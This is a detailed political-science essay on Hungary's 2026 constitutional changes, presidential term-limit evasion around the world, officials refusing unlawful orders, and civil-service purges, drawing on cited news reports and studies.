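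In June the government passed an amendment limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that in practice this keeps Orbán from returning. On 22 June the government published the much longer 17th Amendment, which would end Sulyok's term the day after it took effect. It would also restore a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, including those already serving, among them Polt.

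Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage, including the packing of institutions with Fidesz loyalists, but objects that it gave the public five days to comment and avoided the constitution's existing procedure for impeaching a president. It also compares the restored retirement age of 70 with the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. The parallel is incomplete because the 2011 rule was new, while the limit of 70 had applied until 2013, when Fidesz lifted it to keep five of its preferred judges on the Constitutional Court. Still, a government can restore an old rule without ending the terms of sitting judges.

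The government replied that the matter was urgent and that an inclusive process for a new constitution would follow. According to 24 Канал's *Усунення президента і не тільки*, Magyar said that nobody could thoroughly rebuild the country while a president who had supported dismantling the rule of law stayed in office. The government also had a practical reason to avoid impeachment, because the Constitutional Court, under Polt, would have conducted it.

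Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion, but Parliament did not wait for it. According to Mesazhi's *Parlamenti hungarez shkarkon presidentin Tamás Sulyok nga detyra*, Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July with 139 votes, six more than it needed. Six members voted against and 54 did not vote.

Sulyok called the amendment a shameful abuse of power but signed it on 18 July. ProTV's *Preşedintele Ungariei promulgă până la urmă amendamentul constituţional care îi încheie mandatul* reports him saying that a president cannot ask the Constitutional Court to review an amendment's content. Fidesz had imposed that limit in 2013 to protect its own amendments, and it left Sulyok, the party's own president, without a remedy. He lost his office on 20 July instead of in March 2029.

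The changes at the court took longer. The amendment bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament, or won three elections to it, from standing again. Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz minister, lost his seat on the court as a result, because constitutional judges must be eligible for parliament, according to Felvidék.ma's *Új alkotmánybírót választott a magyar parlament Sonnevend Pál személyében* (2026). Polt and three colleagues left on 1 September because of their age, and another judge's twelve-year term was due to end in November. Parliament filled these six of the court's fifteen seats with Tisza's nominees, the last five on 15 September by 137 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the votes. Five of the six vacancies resulted from the amendment.

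But the majority also gave up some control in the amendment. Portfolio's *Hamvába halt a Fidesz-KDNP bojkottja, megválasztották az új alkotmánybírákat* (2026) reports that new judges now serve nine years instead of twelve and that the judges, rather than parliament, now choose the court's president. On 2 November they elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor and critic of Orbán's constitutional changes, to a three-year term.

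The new head of state is András Baka. Fidesz removed him as chief justice after he criticised its judicial reforms, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled his removal unlawful. That experience gives his view of his predecessor's removal more weight than most. Deutschlandfunk's *Budapest* (2026) reports that he said before his election that a state under the rule of law should not really use such extraordinary measures, but that Hungary under Orbán had become an "occupied state".

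The permanent constitution is still at an early stage. On 4 December 2026 Magyar published a draft law on how to prepare it, open for public comment until 15 January. Under the plan described in Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026), the government would write the text and a body of forty would comment on it. Tisza would nominate ten members, the other parties ten, civil organisations seven, and legal and academic institutions thirteen. The government would have to give detailed reasons for rejecting any of the body's proposals, but the body could not block anything. There is no deadline. Magyar expects the work to take at least a year and says, according to Infostart's *Bejelentés* (2026), that Hungary can have a real constitution only if a referendum confirms it.

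### Restoration or capture?

Magyar's amendment and Orbán's both had the votes, so the two-thirds threshold is no help in telling them apart. They have to be judged by what they do, and a good place to start is Scheppele's earlier test of whether later voters can still replace their leaders.

Much of Hungary's 17th Amendment leaves future governments freer, including one led by Fidesz. It reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and abolishes the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. A leader trying to entrench himself would have little reason to make these changes.

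The ban on long-serving members of parliament is harder to defend. It counts past service, so it falls mainly on Fidesz and the other older parties and hardly affects Tisza, which had never sat in parliament. Fidesz made this complaint to a Venice Commission delegation in late October, arguing that the ban restricts whom voters may choose (Ancsy, 2026, *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*). On Scheppele's test, this is a more serious objection than the one to removing a largely ceremonial president, although the removal drew more attention.

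The repairs discussed above would not have distinguished between the two governments either. If Hungary had required approval by two successive parliaments, Sulyok would have served out his term before Magyar could remove him. If Hungary's court had had India's power to strike down amendments, Polt's court would have ruled in July 2026 on the amendment that removed him. Proportional representation would have denied Fidesz a two-thirds majority in every election it won, but it would also have left Tisza with only 54 percent of the seats. Fidesz, with 38 percent of the vote, could then have vetoed any change to the constitution it had written for itself.

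That drawback seems acceptable before a constitution has been captured, and very serious afterwards. A country in Hungary's position could still accept it later, by using its manufactured majority once and then changing the electoral law so that nobody can have another. Without that change, the next winner inherits the same power. Fidesz has already said that it would review the new judges' appointments after a change of government, and at the 2026 ratio of seats to votes it would need only about 51 percent of the vote to replace them by the same method.

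## How presidents get around term limits

It is much easier to tell whether a president has reached a term limit than whether a constitutional amendment repairs or damages a democracy, which was hard to judge in Hungary. The limit takes effect on a date known years in advance, and nobody has to prove that the president did anything wrong. Impeachment, by contrast, needs evidence and a legislature willing to act on it, and courts usually have to wait for someone to bring a case.

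In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) call a term limit a bright-line rule, meaning that violations are obvious. Their example is China, whose government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could stay beyond his second term. No president in the attempts they studied simply ignored the limit, and each found a procedure or a legal argument for staying.

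### How often presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues studied what happened as presidents' last permitted terms ran out in countries that had presidential term limits at any time since 2000. They found 234 such cases in 106 countries up to August 2018, counting a president twice if he or she reached a limit twice. An attempt to stay in office usually meant a formal step, such as proposing a constitutional amendment or going to court. They did not count jokes or supporters' suggestions.

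They found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. They describe the 60 attempts as about one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their term, although 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. The table gives their counts by main method.

| Main method | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 1 |
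| Governing through a stand-in | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Restarting the count under a new constitution | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The success rates are a poor guide to which method is easiest, because presidents choose a method that suits their political strength. All sixteen amendments classed as abolishing the limit passed, while eleven of the fifteen that would have added a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the strongest presidents ask for the most. They also count an attempt as a success even if the president then loses the election. Their five successes under new constitutions include Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, who won the right to run again in 2012 but lost.

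The study's data end before several of the best-known recent cases. The Africa Center's *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) is more recent and counts 14 African countries whose leaders had stayed for more than two terms after evading a limit. Compliance had been improving until 2015.

### Amending the limit

Most presidents who want to stay past their term limit try to amend the constitution if they can meet the threshold. Once an amendment passes, staying in office is lawful.

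Hugo Chávez needed two referendums to remove presidential term limits in Venezuela. In 2007, voters rejected a package of amendments that included unlimited re-election for the president. In February 2009, he held another referendum on re-election alone, and extended the proposal to governors, mayors and legislators. That gave officials across the country a personal reason to campaign for it, and about 55 percent of voters approved.

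In 2020, Vladimir Putin got around Russia's term limit through a constitutional amendment that disregarded his earlier terms. He had first proposed strengthening the prime minister's office and the State Council, and term-limit researchers writing in Defense One (2020) thought he might use these changes to keep power after leaving the presidency. But in March, a member of parliament proposed that his earlier terms should not count. Parliament agreed, the Constitutional Court approved the change within days, and voters backed the whole package of amendments that summer. The new limit is stricter than the old one, because it allows a president two terms in total instead of two in a row, but Putin can stay until 2036 because his count restarted.

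In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele got around term limits first through the courts and later through an amendment. The constitution barred a president from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021 a newly elected assembly, in which his party and its allies held more than two-thirds of the seats, replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Four months later the new judges ruled that he could run again, and in February 2024 he won about 85 percent of the vote.

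Until January 2025, an amendment to El Salvador's constitution needed the approval of two successive assemblies, with an election in between. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled both the assembly that proposed dropping this requirement in 2024 and the one that ratified the change in January 2025. A single assembly could then amend the constitution with the votes of three-quarters of its members. On 31 July 2025 the assembly did so by 57 votes to 3, allowing unlimited presidential re-election, lengthening the presidential term from five years to six and abolishing the run-off. There was no referendum, and nobody outside the governing alliance had to agree.

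### Asking the courts

A president who can't win a vote to change term limits may need to persuade only a few judges. In 2009 Nicaragua's constitution barred Daniel Ortega from a second consecutive term. He and more than a hundred mayors argued that such limits violated their right to equal treatment, because legislators faced no term limits. The Supreme Court agreed, holding that constitutional values outrank specific rules and that a limit added in 1995 could not override the original 1987 constitution. It also objected that the limit would cause Ortega's "political death".

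Honduras had one of the strictest presidential term limits anywhere. Its constitution allowed a single four-year term and barred from public office anyone who advocated changing that limit. In 2009, after Congress and the courts had blocked President Manuel Zelaya's planned referendum, the army removed him on suspicion of seeking to stay in office. Less than six years later, the Supreme Court struck down the limit. It relied mainly on international human rights law, including the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights.

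The Bolivian case is the hardest to defend because it went against a recent referendum. The 2009 constitution allowed two consecutive terms, and the Constitutional Tribunal had already ruled that Evo Morales's first term didn't count because it began before the constitution took effect. In February 2016 he asked voters to let him run once more, and they narrowly refused. His supporters then asked the Tribunal to allow it. Bolivians elect its judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated.

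In November 2017 the Tribunal removed the limit, again citing human rights. It added that the drafters had never really wanted term limits and had accepted them only to get the constitution adopted. But voters approved the text containing that compromise in 2009. If judges could discard every provision that drafters had accepted reluctantly, few provisions of a negotiated constitution would be secure.

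Morales ran in 2019 and claimed victory in a disputed count. He resigned that November after weeks of protest, a police mutiny and a call from the army's commander to step down. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that the American Convention contains no right to indefinite re-election. The opinion removed the main legal argument used in all three countries, but each president had already run again. Versteeg and colleagues had hoped for such an opinion because presidents find regional courts harder to control than their own. In 2018 another regional court, the Caribbean Court of Justice, had overruled Guyanese judges who sided with a former president seeking another term.

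### Restarting the count, stand-ins and delay

When a country adopts a new constitution, its president can argue that earlier terms no longer count. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire ran for a third term in 2020, arguing that the 2016 constitution had given him a fresh start. The Constitutional Council accepted this, and he won easily while his main opponents boycotted the vote. Alpha Condé of Guinea also won a third term that year under a new constitution, but soldiers overthrew him in 2021. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that many presidents replace a constitution just to stay in office, because the assembly that drafts it may be hard to control. The argument mostly helps a president who already had other reasons for a new constitution, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia in 2009.

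A president can leave office but keep power by installing a stand-in. Putin did this in 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev became president for one term and Putin served as prime minister. But few presidents find a successor as compliant as Medvedev. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior figures in Moi's party who had been passed over left and joined the opposition, which won the election.

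Presidents who delay elections rarely gain more than a year or two, and they need a crisis serious enough to excuse the delay. The exception is Angola, where José Eduardo dos Santos should have left office in 2002, the year a long civil war ended. He stayed another ten years without facing a presidential vote by repeatedly arguing that the country was not ready for elections.

### How attempts fail

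Legal scholars often cite Colombia as proof that a court can enforce a term limit. Álvaro Uribe had already amended the constitution to allow himself a second term, with the Constitutional Court's approval. Congress then approved a referendum on allowing a third, but the court blocked it on 26 February 2010. The judges voted seven to two that there were procedural defects, which Congress might have been able to correct. They also held, five to four, that allowing a third term would change the constitution so deeply as to replace it, which only a constituent assembly could do. They were partly concerned that a president with three terms could choose many of the officials who were supposed to check him.

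Some reports put Uribe's approval at 90 percent, yet he obeyed the court. In Niger the previous year, the Constitutional Court had also ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum on staying in office. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed others, ruled by decree and held the vote anyway. A coup removed him in February 2010, the month of the Colombian decision. The Colombian ruling therefore worked partly because Uribe accepted it, and perhaps also because he expected other officials to obey the court if he did not.

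Up to 2018, Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that had stopped a president from staying in office. By their count, courts helped the president in about 30 percent of the successful attempts. Unexpected resistance defeated twelve of the fifteen amendments that failed. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested, some burned down the parliament building, and the army then forced President Blaise Compaoré out. In Malawi in 2002, an amendment fell three votes short after eight members of the president's own party campaigned against it. Unlike most of the small steps in executive aggrandizement, a proposed amendment gives students, churches, unions and rival parties a single thing to oppose and a deadline for opposing it.

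Different people had to act in Senegal's two cases. In January 2012 the Constitutional Council let President Wade run for a third term because the two-term limit was introduced after he first took office. Riots followed, and at least six people died before the election. His divided opponents united in the run-off behind Macky Sall, who had promised to respect term limits. Wade lost and conceded, so voters ended his presidency after the term limit had failed to.

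Sall ruled out a third term of his own in July 2023, after deadly protests. But in February 2024 he called off that month's election, and parliament moved it to December, which would have kept him in office for months after his term ended on 2 April. This time the Constitutional Council ruled against the president. Sall accepted the decision, the country voted in March, and an opposition candidate, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, took office on the day Sall's term expired. The Council had a much easier question than in 2012, when it had to decide which terms counted. In 2024 it only had to decide whether a president could stay in office after a date that nobody disputed.

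### Should voters be able to keep a president they like?

Term limits can stop voters from choosing the candidate they prefer. Bukele told critics of El Salvador's amendment that most developed countries let their head of government win re-election indefinitely. This is true of most parliamentary democracies, but their parliaments can dismiss a prime minister at any time. A president normally stays until the end of the term, however much support he has lost, so the end of the term matters more.

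*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, an article by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins, describes term limits as a precommitment, by which a country restricts in advance its ability to keep a popular leader. People make such commitments because they expect their later judgement to be less reliable, and in this case they have good reason to. A president in a third term has had years to appoint judges and election officials and to dominate the news, so another victory is weaker evidence of what voters want than the first was.

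Even so, a term limit lets a past majority bind a present one. This objection is strongest where the limit is unpopular and elections remain fair, but that combination seems uncommon. Versteeg and colleagues report that polls in many of the countries they studied found broad, though declining, support for term limits. Bolivian voters also supported their country's limit.

Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that makes them leave for a while than one that bans them for life, because they can hope to return. The break also gives other politicians time to build support. In Russia, however, no rival gained strength while Medvedev was president, and Putin returned in 2012. A compulsory break probably helps only if someone outside the president's control can win the office during it.

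### Hungary's limit on prime ministers

On 15 June 2026, Hungary's parliament passed an eight-year limit on prime ministers, fulfilling a campaign promise by Magyar, as Jungehuelsing reports in *Ungarisches Parlament begrenzt Amtszeit des Regierungschefs* (2026). According to Radio Nacional's *Parlamenti hungarez e kufizoi mandatin e Kryeministrit*, the eight years need not be consecutive, all service since 2 May 1990 counts, and a serving prime minister's mandate ends when they reach the limit. The vote was 135 to 50, with six abstentions.

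Fidesz objects that Hungary's eight-year limit on prime ministers currently bars only Orbán, according to Babel's *В Угорщині премʼєр більше не зможе бути на посаді понад вісім років*. This is correct, since no other prime minister since 1990 has served close to eight years. The limit will also apply to Magyar, but not before 2034. Until then it restrains only the leader he has just defeated, whereas term limits normally restrain the person in power. When the United States adopted its two-term limit in 1951, it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, so that nobody could say the rule was aimed at him.

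There is a reasonable case for counting past service. If Hungary had counted only future service, Orbán could have returned for eight more years after the twenty he had already served. Ouattara used that kind of fresh start to stay in office. A country that wants to limit long rule has to count the years that prompted the limit. But Hungarian voters had removed Orbán two months earlier without such a rule, so counting his past service was less urgent than it would have been while he was winning, and it gave Fidesz a fair complaint about an otherwise sensible law.

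The limit on prime ministers may also be easier to get around than a limit on presidents. It does not stop Orbán from leading Fidesz while someone else serves as prime minister. In Poland, Jarosław Kaczyński led the largest party in the government that took office in 2015, and he dominated that government without being prime minister. Moi lost his influence over the succession once his party split, but a party leader who decides who may stand for parliament has more control over a prime minister than a retired president has over his successor.

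## Checks that depend on people refusing to cooperate

A term limit can't remove a president unless people act on it. Election officials have to reject his candidacy papers, and soldiers and police have to take orders from someone else. The political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory on this dependence in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, because police and soldiers have to inflict it.

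Sharp adds that rulers need more help the more closely they want to control a society. But scattered refusals achieve little, because a ruler can deal with people one at a time. He therefore stresses the importance of bodies whose members can act together, such as unions, religious groups and local governments. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls his view the consent theory of power and notes that passive acquiescence counts as consent, so an official who dislikes an order but signs it helps the ruler as much as an enthusiast does.

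The best-known numbers come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among nonviolent campaigns, defections by the security forces multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46. The study counted a defection only when the forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale.

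That figure can't mean that success became 46 times as likely, because nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defections. E-International Relations' review of the researchers' later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives a smaller increase in the probability of success, 60 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth also warn that their design can't show that defections cause success. Soldiers may desert a government because it is already falling. The data probably also overrepresent successful campaigns, since those that a government crushes early leave few records.

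Most of these campaigns also brought crowds into the street. Executive aggrandizement more often requires one official's signature, so individual cases are more informative about it.

### What counts as refusal

A person needed to carry out an order can refuse by declining, delaying or resigning, whether the order is a formal instruction or a phone call. Someone who declines stays in post, and the order is not carried out until a superior finds another way to do it. Delay leaves the order in force, so it helps only if something else intervenes in the meantime. Resignation leaves a vacancy that a more willing person can fill.

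Leaking differs from refusal because colleagues may still carry out the order after a journalist has heard about it. Open resistance goes further than refusal, because a person who blockades a ministry or arrests a president is also trying to stop other people from acting.

### American election officials, 2020

After losing the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump pressed officials in several states to change or withhold the results. Joe Biden had won Georgia by 11,779 votes, and officials there had counted the ballots three times, once by hand. On 2 January 2021 Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, and asked him to find 11,780 votes. Raffensperger told him that his information was wrong and did not change the results.

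In Michigan, a board of two Republicans and two Democrats needed three votes to certify the result. One Republican abstained. The other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify because he thought the law gave the board no other choice.

Raffensperger and his wife received death threats, and Georgia's legislature removed him as chair of the State Election Board. But Trump had no power to dismiss him, and Republican voters renominated him in 2022 over a challenger Trump supported. Michigan Republicans did not nominate Van Langevelde for another term. The results in both states stood, although 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject electoral votes from at least one state.

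### Brazil's military commanders, 2022

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 and had to leave office on 1 January. Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, the army commander at the time, later testified to Brazil's supreme court that on 7 December an aide read out parts of a document that pointed towards a state of siege or a military law-and-order operation (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Termo de Assentada*, 2025). He said Bolsonaro called it a study and did not ask for opinions, and that further meetings discussed more concrete measures.

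On 14 December the defence minister called in the commanders to show them a draft decree. According to Jornal do Tocantins, the air force commander, Carlos Baptista Júnior, told police he understood that the decree would stop the elected government from taking office. He refused to accept the document and left early.

Freire Gomes testified that he had warned Bolsonaro that there was no sign of electoral fraud, that the decree could put him in prison, and that one exceptional measure would lead to others. He said Bolsonaro agreed and did not raise the subject again. Baptista remembered Freire Gomes speaking more bluntly and saying he would have to arrest Bolsonaro if the president went ahead. Freire Gomes denies giving any arrest order. Baptista also testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, offered Bolsonaro his troops (Correio Braziliense, 2025).

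Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case, said the coup failed only because the army and air force chiefs would not join it, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). Moraes was an alleged target of the plot and may not be impartial, but one of the plotters gave a similar explanation. The Ministério Público Federal, the federal prosecution service, quoted a recording in which this plotter says his armed group was waiting for word from the president, who backed out when the generals withdrew their support. The plotter was complaining that the generals had betrayed Bolsonaro, so he had no reason to flatter them, although he may have heard the story second-hand.

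Refusing brought abuse from Bolsonaro's allies. His running mate, General Walter Braga Netto, told an associate to make life hell for Baptista and his family, according to messages in a police report quoted by IHU (2024). A Senado Federal document records that a congressional inquiry accused Freire Gomes of dereliction of duty. But Garnier, who complied, was punished far more severely. The court sentenced him to 24 years in prison, according to Brasil Wire, and Bolsonaro to 27, as Rahn and Inayatullah (2025) report in *Brazil*.

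### Polish judges under the disciplinary regime

Poland's Law and Justice government gave parliament control over the council that nominates judges and created a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court. Judges were then supposed to treat the council's nominees as properly appointed. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, instead ordered parliament's staff to produce the lists of people who had endorsed the council's members, so he could check whether a colleague's appointment was valid. The Chamber suspended him in February 2020 and cut his pay by 40 percent. The same month, a new law made it a disciplinary offence to question another judge's appointment.

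The Chamber suspended Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, that November. He had let journalists hear a ruling that embarrassed the governing party, and he refused to recognise the Chamber as a court. In July 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the disciplinary regime broke EU law, and that October it began fining Poland €1 million a day. Parliament abolished the Chamber in 2022, and both men returned to work that year.

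But the council survived. By the time Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023, more than 2,000 judges had accepted appointments or promotions through it. The judges who refused kept the question of its legality before the European courts, but they could not stop their colleagues from taking the jobs.

### The prosecutors in the Adams case, 2025

On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting US deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove wrote that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. His main reason was that the case kept Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wanted the charges dismissed in a way that let the government bring them again.

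Danielle Sassoon, whom the administration had put in charge of the Manhattan office three weeks earlier, objected in a letter to the attorney general that this looked like a bargain, and resigned. Adams and Bove denied any bargain. Bove moved the case to Washington, where five more lawyers resigned, and then the lead prosecutor in New York resigned too. Bove then told the remaining lawyers in the department's anti-corruption section to find someone who would sign. A veteran prosecutor agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues' jobs.

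The government needed a judge's approval to drop the case. In April the judge, Dale Ho, dismissed it permanently, because otherwise the government could have used the threat of new charges to control the mayor. The public resignations had shown him why that mattered. At least seven people gave up their posts, though most could expect to find good work at private law firms.

### When nearly everyone complied

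During India's Emergency, refusals were rare and had little effect. On the night of 25 June 1975, the president signed the proclamation on Indira Gandhi's advice, before her cabinet had seen it. Ministers approved it the next morning, after the police had arrested opposition leaders. The government eventually detained more than 100,000 people. A later commission of inquiry found that officials had signed detention orders without examining the grounds.

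Nine high courts held that detainees could still challenge their detention, but the Supreme Court overruled them in 1976. In January 1977, the government passed over the only dissenter, H. R. Khanna, for chief justice, and he resigned.

When El Salvador's assembly replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber on 1 May 2021, the outgoing judges ruled that night that their dismissal was unconstitutional. Police escorted the replacements into the building anyway, and no official who had the power to enforce the ruling did.

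### The conditions for effective refusal

The table compares the six cases on four conditions that could plausibly make refusal more effective.

| Case | Several people had to agree | Order plainly unlawful | Protection or other work | Outsiders soon knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US election officials, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Results stood |
| Brazilian commanders, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | No decree |
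| Polish judges, 2019–22 | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Chamber abolished, council remained |
| US prosecutors, 2025 | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Case dropped permanently |
| India, 1975 | No | Disputed | Little | No | Carried out |
| El Salvador, 2021 | No, one alliance had the votes | Disputed | Little | Yes | Carried out |

The orders failed completely only where several people had to agree and the order was plainly unlawful. Six well-known cases can't establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect the number of people who must agree to matter. Suppose an order needs all of twenty officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 64 percent. If any one of the twenty can carry out the order alone, the chance that all of them refuse is only 12 percent, even if each has a 90 percent chance of refusing. Real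 officials watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, the second example roughly explains why seven resignations could not save the Adams case.

Trump's position in 2020 was closer to that of a leader who needs everyone to cooperate. Biden had 306 electoral votes and needed 270, so he would still have won if the results had been reversed in any two of the states that Trump disputed. Trump therefore needed cooperation in at least three. Bolsonaro needed the army, and the navy's offer to help was not enough. For the same reason, it is harder to bring a federal criminal case than to drop one, since an indictment for a serious crime normally requires a grand jury's agreement as well as a prosecutor's.

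When an order is plainly unlawful, people can reach the same conclusion without consulting each other. Bolsonaro's plan took the form of a state of siege, which Brazil's constitution allows, but the commanders could see that there were no grounds for one. The supreme court judge Cármen Lúcia (2025) pointed out in *Introdução ao Voto na AP 2668* that attempting a coup was also a crime under a 2021 law that Bolsonaro and three of his co-defendants had signed. The Adams order was harder to judge because a justice department may normally drop a case, so Sassoon objected to the reason for dropping this one.

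Legal protection and other work make it easier for officials to refuse an order, though they don't make the refusal effective. Polish judges could appeal to European courts, and the American prosecutors had other careers. Officials without either have much more to lose. A government can also remove the officials it expects to refuse before it gives the order.

Publicity seems to matter less than one might expect. Brazil's commanders stopped the decree without publicity, and the court released their testimony only in March 2024, according to JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings to discuss* (2024). El Salvador's judges failed as a check even though events unfolded in public. Publicity helps most when someone who learns of the order has the power to act on it, as Judge Ho did.

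### Does refusal only buy time?

Refusing to cooperate often only buys time, but time can be enough when there is a deadline. American officials had to hold out until Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and Brazil's commanders until 1 January 2023, when the presidents who had pressed them no longer held power. In South Korea, a few hours were enough. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, but 190 members voted to end it less than three hours later. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says commanders who refused orders probably prevented something worse, and warns that nobody would be left to refuse if AI replaced such people.

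The Polish judges had no such date to wait for. Their refusals lasted long enough for a European court to rule and then for voters to remove the government, but nobody could have promised them either outcome in 2019. If there is no deadline and no other institution that might intervene, the government can find someone else who will cooperate.

### Officials who obstruct elected governments

Refusal can also obstruct a government that is acting lawfully. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court had upheld their right to marry. She also stopped her deputies from issuing them, until a judge jailed her for five days. Bove accused Sassoon of similar obstruction, writing that she had no right to put her reading of the Constitution above an elected president's policies.

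The danger is greater when the person refusing commands troops. In 2009, General Romeo Vásquez of Honduras refused to let the army distribute ballots for a referendum that the courts had blocked. President Zelaya dismissed him, and the Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement. Four days after the dismissal, soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him out of the country. The general's refusal was defensible, but the army had no lawful power to expel a president.

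These cases suggest a fairly narrow rule. Officials may refuse to act if they give a legal reason, but they should accept a court's decision and leave others free to act. Sassoon kept to this, while Davis and the Honduran army did not. Freire Gomes kept to it if he only warned Bolsonaro, though arresting a president during a coup attempt might have been lawful too. The rule also limits what refusal can achieve. Sassoon left other prosecutors free to act, and Bove got the signature he wanted the day after she resigned.

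## Purges and loyalty tests in the civil service

Bove needed only a day to find someone who would sign the Adams dismissal. A government can avoid even that delay by removing the people likely to refuse before it gives the order. How easily it can do so depends largely on employment law. An official whom a minister can dismiss at will may lose her job the same day she refuses. She may keep it if the minister has to give a reason, produce evidence and face an appeal, requirements that also make him explain to outsiders why he wants to remove her.

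The United States built this protection in stages. In *Maurene Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, a ruling on a dismissed prosecutor, federal judge Furman (2026) recounts how federal jobs once went to supporters of whichever party had won. Congress began to end this "spoils system" with the Pendleton Act of 1883. Since the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, agencies may remove most career employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give notice and hear the employee's reply. Agencies can still dismiss people for misconduct or poor work.

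The law professor Bednar (2026) argues in *Slaughter's Silence* that protected officials are freer to give their superiors unwelcome advice and to report lawbreaking. In 2024, 72 percent of federal employees believed they could report a violation of the law without fear of reprisal, but in a more recent survey only 22.5 percent were confident of this. The questions differed slightly, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond, but these factors are unlikely to explain most of the drop of about 50 points.

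### Turkey's purge and the ByLock lists

Erdoğan's government blamed the failed coup of 15 July 2016 on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a US-based cleric and former ally. The next day, the council that oversees judges suspended 2,745 of them, which suggests that it already had a list. Over the following two years, the government dismissed about 125,000 public employees by emergency decree. The decrees named them, gave no individual reasons and barred them from public employment for life.

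At first those dismissed had no effective appeal, because Turkish courts held that they could not review emergency decrees. In 2017 the government created a commission to hear complaints. By early 2023 it had decided about 127,000 cases and found for the applicant in about 18,000, or 14 percent.

Much of the evidence came from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that prosecutors said only Gülen's followers used. Turkey's intelligence agency obtained data from the app's server, and the authorities compiled lists of users, partly from records of phones that had connected to the server. But for a time anyone could download ByLock from app stores, and a connection to the server did not prove that someone had used the app. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor acknowledged that 11,480 phone numbers had connected involuntarily because other apps had redirected the phones to ByLock's server.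 The following month the government reinstated about 1,800 public employees.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the ByLock evidence in September 2023, in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, lost his job by decree and was then sentenced to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly on evidence that he had used the ByLock app. The offence requires knowledge and intent, but Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of both. The European Court held, by eleven votes to six, that this violated the ban on punishment without law. It also found his trial unfair, partly because he had no proper chance to challenge the data. About 8,500 similar cases were pending before the court. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya in 2024 and convicted him again.

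### Laws that remove officials

Governments that want to remove fewer people can do it through ordinary legislation. In July 2010, two months after Orbán's government took office, a new law let Hungarian ministries dismiss officials without giving reasons. The Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2011 but let ministries keep using it until the end of May. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *K.M.C. v. Hungary*, that an official could not effectively challenge a dismissal without knowing the reasons for it. By then parliament had passed a replacement that required a reason but accepted a superior's loss of confidence as one.

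A government can also remove an official by abolishing the office and creating a similar one. Hungary removed its data protection commissioner this way at the end of 2011, nearly three years before his term expired. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but he did not get the job back. In Poland, a law that took effect in January 2016 ended the employment of about 1,600 senior civil servants within 30 days unless their offices offered them new terms.

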